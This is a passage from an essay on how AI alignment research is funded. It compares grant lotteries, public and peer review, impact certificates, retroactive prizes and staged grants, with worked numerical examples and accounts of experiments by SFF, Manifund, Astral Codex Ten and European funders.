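Recommenders also have very little time. SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after an initial filter, and recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours on them, or nine minutes each. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had about as long for each pair of research ideas, and as a group they did no better than chance. Zvi has always spent longer than 30 hours, sometimes several times longer, and already knew many of the applicants, but he still thought the process was breaking down because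 there were so many applications. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by another recommender, argues that everyone has to evaluate nearly everything, that SFF keeps little institutional knowledge about organisations, and that several recommenders were predictably poor choices.

Evaluators with little time will tend to favour applicants they already know. After an earlier round, *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* noted that most of the money had gone to organisations openly associated with effective altruism. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their area, which gives them more time for the others but may leave an unusual project with no reader.

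The platform's application form has four required sections: what the applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics. Evaluators therefore have to supply much of the theory of impact themselves. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that few reliable signs distinguish good grants from bad ones, and that even fewer are hard to game. Asking less of applicants gives them less to embellish, but evaluators still have an incentive to persuade donors, because they earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them ($40,000 on $2 million). Donors have to judge evaluators mainly by their arguments and reputations, because the results of most grants are years away.

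### Drawing lots

When reviewers can't tell which of several good proposals is best, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers discard the weak proposals, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The British Academy has done this since 2023 for its Small Research Grants in the humanities and social sciences, which are worth up to £10,000 each. Its reviewers judge only whether an application is good enough to enter the draw. RoRI reports that more than 2,000 applications had entered by February 2025.

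Since the change, the Academy has had more non-white applicants and applicants from a wider range of places in the UK. People who expect reviewers to favour famous universities may see a lottery as a fairer chance. But other things could have changed at the same time, and a broader set of applicants doesn't show that the research is any better or worse. The Academy is still monitoring more detailed outcomes in a trial, and has extended the lottery to a second scheme, for early-career researchers.

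Other funders leave less to chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its reviewers can't choose between proposals near the funding line. In a scheme for daring ideas, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany let a jury choose its favourites, then drew more winners by lot from the other proposals the jury thought good enough.

How much value a funder loses by using a lottery depends on how well reviewers' scores predict value. The table shows the average value of the funded projects for two possible correlations between scores and value, if a funder can support 10 of every 100 applicants. Values are in standard deviations above the average application.

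| How the funder fills ten places | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly by score | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Top 8 by score, then 2 drawn from the next 4 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Drawn from the top 20 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Drawn from the top 50 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Drawing lots between borderline proposals, as the Swiss do, loses almost none of the benefit of selection, while drawing from everything above a low threshold loses more than half. With a correlation of 0.1, that benefit is small, and the reviewers' time saved might be worth more to the funder than the quality lost.

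The table also assumes that scores are equally informative at every level. If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't rank good ones, as several of the studies in Gallo and Glisson's review suggested, a lottery among the top 20 does no worse than choosing by score. Li and Agha's results suggest the opposite. Nintil notes that the NIH reviewers were good at spotting future hits, but added nothing to applicants' past records in screening out research that few people would cite. A partial lottery would then use reviewers only for screening, which they do worse than spotting hits. Nintil suggests using past publications to draw up a shortlist and having reviewers choose from it. Reviewers may still be needed to screen out very poor proposals, which the NIH data leave out because they cover only funded grants.

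A lottery also changes what applicants gain by exaggerating. When a funder ranks proposals by score, a more impressive theory of impact can improve almost anyone's chances. In a lottery, reviewers decide only whether a proposal is good enough to enter, so an applicant who is sure to pass gains nothing from further polishing. Applicants near the threshold still benefit. The lower the threshold, the easier it is for a language model to write something that passes, so a lottery might attract many quick applications, each with the same chance as a careful one.

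Choosing alignment projects by lot is also difficult because some could do harm. A threshold that checks only competence would let a skilled team with a dangerous plan into the draw. To exclude such projects, reviewers would have to judge their likely effects, so the funder would still need some form of theory of impact.

### What a lottery makes measurable

Applicants who win a draw differ from those who lose it only by chance, so a funder that follows both groups can measure the average counterfactual value of its grants. If the losers find money elsewhere and do equally well, the grants made little difference. Checking FutureSearch's forecasts of how much a donation helps would require the same comparison. It may take hundreds of projects, and although the British Academy has that many, most alignment funders don't.

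Testing whether reviewers can predict results takes fewer projects and doesn't require tracking unfunded proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation's design allows one such test, since the jury's favourites should do better than the projects drawn by lot if the jury can rank good proposals. A funder can learn more if it keeps reviewers' scores and draws some winners by lot from the whole range, because funding only high scorers makes the reviewers' skill harder to detect. If scores correlate at 0.4 with results, it would need about 47 completed projects for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship, compared with about 270 if it funded only the top-scoring 7.5%.

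Choosing by lot helps more when testing weak predictors, and a theory of impact is probably one. If reviewers scored it separately and that score had a correlation of 0.2 with results, a funder that drew its winners by lot would need about 195 projects to detect the correlation. A funder that chose the top 7.5% on that score would need about 1,200. Neither test would work with the British Academy's yes-or-no reviews, because they produce no scores to compare with results.

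A funder can draw only some of its winners by lot. If a fund made 60 grants a year from 800 applications and drew ten of the winners at random from all applicants, it would have the 47 projects in about five years. Its gain in average value from selecting by score would fall by about 13%.

### Letting applicants and the public review

The Volkswagen Foundation is also testing distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. This gives the funder as many reviewers as applicants, and everyone has a reason to take part. RoRI reports that about 74% of participants who gave feedback trusted the process to fund the best research fairly, and 70% thought it would find more adventurous proposals than the foundation's usual panels. These opinions don't show that applicants predict results better than panels do. In alignment, applicants would at least include specialists,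 who predicted results better than other reviewers in the Novo Nordisk study.

Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. In a large competition they have little to gain from this. If 100 people compete for ten grants, and one of them reviews five proposals and manages to eliminate them all, that person's chance of winning rises from 10% to 10.5%. If 20 people compete for two grants, it rises from 10% to 13.3%. Alignment competitions are often small, and reviewers may know whose work competes with their own. A funder could have applicants review proposals from a different competition, though that would make it harder to give them proposals in their specialism.

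A new website, grantmaking.ai, opened review to an even wider group in 2026. It offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for work on existential risks from AI, with decisions due by 28 July. Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed the applications, which were mostly public, and anyone could comment on them. People changing careers or doing exploratory work could apply on the basis of their past work, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*. Grantees must post public updates every quarter, but a few months of updates can show only whether the projects have started well.

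Adding reviewers should reduce noise, but only if they think independently. Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.25, about the same as in Norway. Averaging three independent reviews raises the reliability to 0.50, and averaging ten raises it to 0.77. If the ten reviewers read each other's comments first, and half of the variation in their errors becomes shared, the reliability falls to 0.38. Their average would then be less reliable than that of three independent reviewers, although their agreement would look more convincing. The organisers of grantmaking.ai considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for the first round.

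Public comments may also lean towards praise. *We're building grantmaking.ai* drew questions about possible harms, and the team replied that these included damaging public criticism, gaming and popularity contests. The team was considering whether to show negative comments only to verified funders. In a small field, few people will publicly criticise someone who may review their next application, so the comments could lack the specialist objections that a funder most needs.

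The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away as regrantors. They intend this as a way for people to become grantmakers by building a public record of good judgment. If the organisers hand out these budgets soon after the round, they will have to reward comments that seem convincing, because nobody will yet know which ones were right. A commenter's record would be much better evidence by 2028, when the organisers could check whether the projects the commenter praised or doubted had produced anything useful.

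## Paying for results after the work is done

A funder that distrusts forecasts can use retroactive funding, which means paying for work after it is done, according to how it turned out. Researchers who can't afford to work unpaid can sell an investor the right to some or all of the later payment. This right is called an impact certificate and works much like a share in a company.

Suppose an investor thinks a project has a 0.3 chance of success and expects a final funder to pay $20,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The certificate is then worth 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000, the most the investor should pay for it now. If the project needs $5,000, it goes ahead, and the investor gains $1,000 on average if the estimate is right. If the true chance is only 0.2, the investor loses $1,000 on average.

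When funders pay for results, investors rather than grantmakers have to predict which projects will succeed, and they lose money when they are wrong. An investor who keeps funding bad projects because their proposals are persuasive will run out of money, while a grantmaker who does the same may never find out that the projects were bad. However, investors are predicting what the final funder will pay, which may differ from what a project is worth.

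The price is lower when the payment is delayed or uncertain. If the payment is five years away and the investor could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the $6,000 falls to about $3,700. If there is also only a 70% chance that the final funder will still be buying, it falls to about $2,600.

Projects that will probably fail need very large final payments. The central reader gives the deception detector an 8.4% chance of working and being used by at least one developer. An investor who put up the £300,000 would need at least £3.6 million for that result, even with no allowance for delay. The hopeful reader would accept £1.8 million. The most hopeful investor will usually outbid the others, so the optimizer's curse applies to investors too.

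### Early purchases and prizes

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace planned to spend $10,000 in 2015 on work that people had already finished. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) lists eight submissions. They evaluated five and bought two. One was Kuhn's review of research on donation matching, and they bought half of it at a price of about $1,200 for the whole. They left one applicant's mentoring unevaluated because its value seemed too hard to assess, and another's part in getting papers translated because they couldn't separate it from the translators' work.

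The Impact Purchase had spent $5,000 by December and was attracting few new applicants. Its organizers simplified the last round by asking sellers for only a one-sentence description and a price. They also dropped a pricing method designed to reward honesty, because it had made the process much more burdensome for everyone. Evaluating small, varied projects accurately took more time than such small payments justified, even though the work was already finished.

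Christiano also funded the AI Alignment Prize, which began in 2017 and paid for ideas that people had already published. The table shows its last three rounds, as reported by its organisers, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018).

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
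| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average payment per entry rose fivefold while participation fell, though the number of people fell less than the number of entries because the last round limited each person to one entry. Slepnev suggested ending the prize. He explained in the discussion of *AI alignment prize round 4 winners* that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that offering ten times as much would probably attract mostly bad entries.

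Several readers lost interest in the prize because the winners seemed to be established researchers who would have done the work anyway. One reader said that no winner had a full-time project outside alignment. Alexander Turner, whom the Long-Term Future Fund later supported, replied that he had developed his first winning idea in his spare time while researching molecule design. Vanessa Kosoy thought her winning essay would probably not exist, or would have come much later, without the prize. The prize therefore seems to have led to some new work, but nobody surveyed the entrants to find out how much.

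In an earlier round, a reader questioned giving first prize to a 67-page paper that was already under way. Christiano answered that paying only for work the prize had caused would force every winner to make it look plausible that the prize had caused theirs, and that he wanted good alignment work to be consistently funded in any case. This is a reasonable aim for a prize, but a funder who shares it can't use the number of good entries to measure counterfactual value.

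### Impact certificates since 2023

Astral Codex Ten and Manifund tested the full arrangement, including investors, in 2023 on small projects related to forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the median valuations added up to $21,125. Scott Alexander and Manifund's Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125. Three projects made a profit. The most successful, a set of rationality workshops at the University of Maryland, returned $7,500 on an investment of $300.

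The final funders disagreed with many of the investors' choices. The largest investment, $8,000, subsidised betting on a prediction market, and the judges struggled to see what this added to the bets people were already making there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts as news, because its founder valued it at $20,000. The founder built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Investors were right to refuse the founder's price, but an ordinary grant for the cost of the work could have supported a project the judges liked. Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10.

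A larger round followed in 2024 for proposals that Alexander had declined to fund. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a $50,000 campaign for an animal rights law in Norway that Alexander expects to fail. An investor who disagrees pays $25,000 for half of it. If the law passes, and an animal charity would have paid $75,000 for a campaign certain to succeed, the investor receives half of that, $37,500. A proposal can therefore go ahead even if the usual funder finds its theory of impact unconvincing.

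Five final funders agreed to take part, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Investors were harder to find. Manifund (2024) reports that only 12 projects reached their minimum funding, raising about $50,000 in total. To attract more interest, a donor gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, plus another $5,000 to one who wrote especially thoughtful comments. Investors could give any profits only to charity. Because the donor supplied the money, the volunteers risked none of their own, which removed much of the penalty for bad predictions.

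The final funders were supposed to pay in 2025. That July, in Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2025)* (2025), Alexander joked that he had forgotten about the certificates until Chen reminded him, and opened a form for requesting payment. He had not yet dealt with them when he announced his new grants that autumn, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). No later payments appear to be public, and the Long-Term Future Fund has since closed. Investors in 2024 had to predict how the final funders would behave as well as whether the projects would succeed.

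Manifund also tried certificates for essay contests. Scene Wiki's *Manifund* reproduces an example in which a writer with a 10% chance of winning $50,000 sells the rights to the prize for $7,500 to an investor who thinks the chance is 20%. The writer gets a guaranteed income and the investor expects a profit. Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI had first prizes of that size (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). But only five essays had certificates, partly because Manifund had approached the organisers too late for an official partnership, and none of the five won.

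In another round, Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects that had helped the prediction site Manifold. The best of them had received no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. By spring 2024, it had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

Interest had faded further by 2026. *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund's account of these experiments, reports that nobody signed up for a conference session on the markets' future, although Christiano and Alexander were among the conference's speakers. Manifund still considers such markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, but thinks small ones aren't worth the complication. It now suggests that founders set up ordinary companies, so that small funders can buy shares early and large funders can pay the company for good work later.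 Shares would be a more familiar contract, but large funders would still need to pay. Otherwise, the shares would be worth only what the company might earn from customers, which may have little to do with reducing risk.

### What finished work leaves uncertain

A judge of finished work can see the early links of its theory of impact, but usually still has to guess the later ones. The Maryland workshops attracted 60 students instead of the expected ten. To value the workshops, Alexander imagined that 5% of students over three years would become committed to rationality or effective altruism, that half of those would have done so anyway, and that two of the rest would each do $100,000 of good. This suggested that the project might be worth $100,000, but Alexander distrusted the method. The judges, who all knew how many students had come, gave a median value of $7,500.

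Waiting narrows such disagreements. Before the detector project starts, the hopeful reader's estimate of its chance of averting a harm is more than nine times the cautious reader's. Once a developer has adopted the software, only the last two links remain uncertain, and the hopeful estimate is 2.4 times the cautious one (6.3% against 2.6%).

Judges may also read too much into early results. One project the 2023 investors supported, David Rhys-Bernard's *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects*, collected 25,000 forecasts about seven randomised experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, forecasters strongly overestimated how closely short-run results are related to long-run ones. A funder that pays after six months could easily make the same mistake.

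The judges disagreed most about an unfinished project, a market for funding investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, a comment defending the high figure gave the project a 5% to 10% chance of being worth more than $1 million. Retroactive funding was meant to make such forecasts unnecessary, so Alexander offered the founder and main investor a choice between $1,000 now and up to $10,000 once the project had finished. Waiting made financial sense only if they expected the later payment to average more than $1,000, for example because they saw more than a 10% chance of receiving the full $10,000. But more time does not always bring agreement, as the dispute over RLHF shows.

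Sellers of finished work can also tell a good story about it. AI Safety Tokyo, a study group, applied to sell the impact of its first year, which its founder had paid for himself. It reported 47 weekly meetings, 52 different attendees, and at least four mid-career people drawn towards AI safety. The founder wrote of his qualifications, "I tried it, and it worked. I must, therefore, have been qualified." The attendance figures are much better evidence than a plan to hold meetings. But a buyer would have to rely largely on the founder's account to judge whether those four people would have moved towards AI safety anyway. The founder did acknowledge in the application that interest in AI safety was growing in Japan for other reasons, but a less candid seller could have left that out.

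Even a prize for finished research can reward a theory of impact. When Kosoy's essay won first prize in 2018, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the most important thing about it was that it explained why Kosoy was working on these problems. The judges were rewarding an argument about future research, though the explanation may well have been valuable to other researchers.

Funders could ask for a dated prediction before the work starts, which would make it harder to adjust a project's story about its impact afterwards. They should still be willing to pay for successes that nobody predicted, or they would reject projects like Neuronpedia, which began as a game and became a research tool.

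### Rewarding harmful gambles

Retroactive funding can make a harmful project profitable. Suppose a project costs $30,000 and is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $3 million of harm. On average, it does a net $1 million of harm. If a final funder pays $100,000 for success and nothing for failure, the certificate is worth $50,000 on average, so an investor who cares only about profit will fund the project.

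The funder could require a deposit that the investor would lose if the project did harm. In this example, a deposit of $40,000 would reduce the expected profit to zero. But someone would have to recognise the harm and trace it to the project, and no investor could put up a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe.

Alexander considered AI safety and community building especially risky in this respect. According to Scene Wiki's *impact market*, he planned to screen out projects that might do severe harm before investors saw them in the 2024 round, and to encourage final funders not to buy work that they thought could have caused harm when it began. Refusing to buy such work removes the reward for a lucky gamble if final funders can still judge the original risk fairly. That is difficult once a project has gone well, because the dangers tend to look smaller.

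A strict version of the rule would also exclude much useful alignment research, since almost any advance might speed up AI progress. A funder could instead refuse to buy work whose likely harms outweighed its likely benefits at the start. To apply that rule, the funder would have to reconstruct the project's theory of impact, including how the project could have gone wrong. Applicants for ordinary grants aren't penalized for harm they cause either, but their funder can consider the danger before the work begins. In a market without screening, a project needs only one investor willing to ignore the danger.

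### Small grants first

Researchers need an income while they work, and investors have been scarce. According to a machine-written abstract of Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, large funders often have to rely on predictions to get projects started, though gradually scaling up small successful projects is an alternative. In a staged grant, a single funder does this by paying for a small first stage in advance and deciding whether to continue after seeing what the team produced.

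For the deception detector, the first stage could be a £50,000 comparison with a linear probe over six months, with the remaining £250,000 depending on the result. Suppose that 80% of the detectors that would eventually work pass this test, and so do 25% of those that wouldn't. Given the central reader's 40% chance that the detector works, the chance of passing is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.47.

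The funder would spend £167,500 on average instead of £300,000. It would lose a fifth of the successes, but each working detector would cost less. The table compares this with a theoretical project that has the same budget and a 10% chance of an important result. After six months, half of the theoretical projects that will succeed look promising, but so do 40% of those that will fail.

| Project | Cost per success, funded in full at the start | Cost per success, funded in two stages |
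|---|---|---|
| Deception detector | £750,000 | £523,000 |
| Theoretical research | £3.00 million | £3.05 million |

Staging makes a working detector about 30% cheaper, because the early test is informative. But staging makes the theoretical result slightly more expensive, because the funder stops half of the projects that would have succeeded and learns little by doing so.

The funder learns from a first stage whether the team can do the work, how quickly it works, and whether the method is promising. This is most useful for newcomers, who have little track record. When the Alignment Prize ended, Slepnev similarly concluded that beginners need gradual rewards more than a single high-stakes competition.

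Regrantors have sometimes informally given grants in stages. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000, mainly for computing costs, to alignment research led by Ethan Perez. Two months later, after seeing the team's progress and learning that it still needed money, Aschenbrenner gave another $200,000. Timaeus also grew in stages. It began as a planned six-month project and went on to receive multi-million-dollar grants and take part in the merger behind Manifund's 53-fold calculation. However, according to Manifund, Timaeus received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund within a few months of its first grant, so it had had little time to produce results.

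Short stages can also change what researchers work on, because a team that must show progress in six months has a reason to choose a problem that will produce something visible by then. One commenter on the Alignment Prize argued that people will spend six months working out an idea only if they trust that the reward will still be there at the end. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long appointments may have encouraged risk-taking for a similar reason. For slow theoretical work, a funder could make the first stage two or three years long and ask a specialist to read the unfinished arguments. The funder would have to commit more money before learning anything, and the specialist might misjudge the work too.
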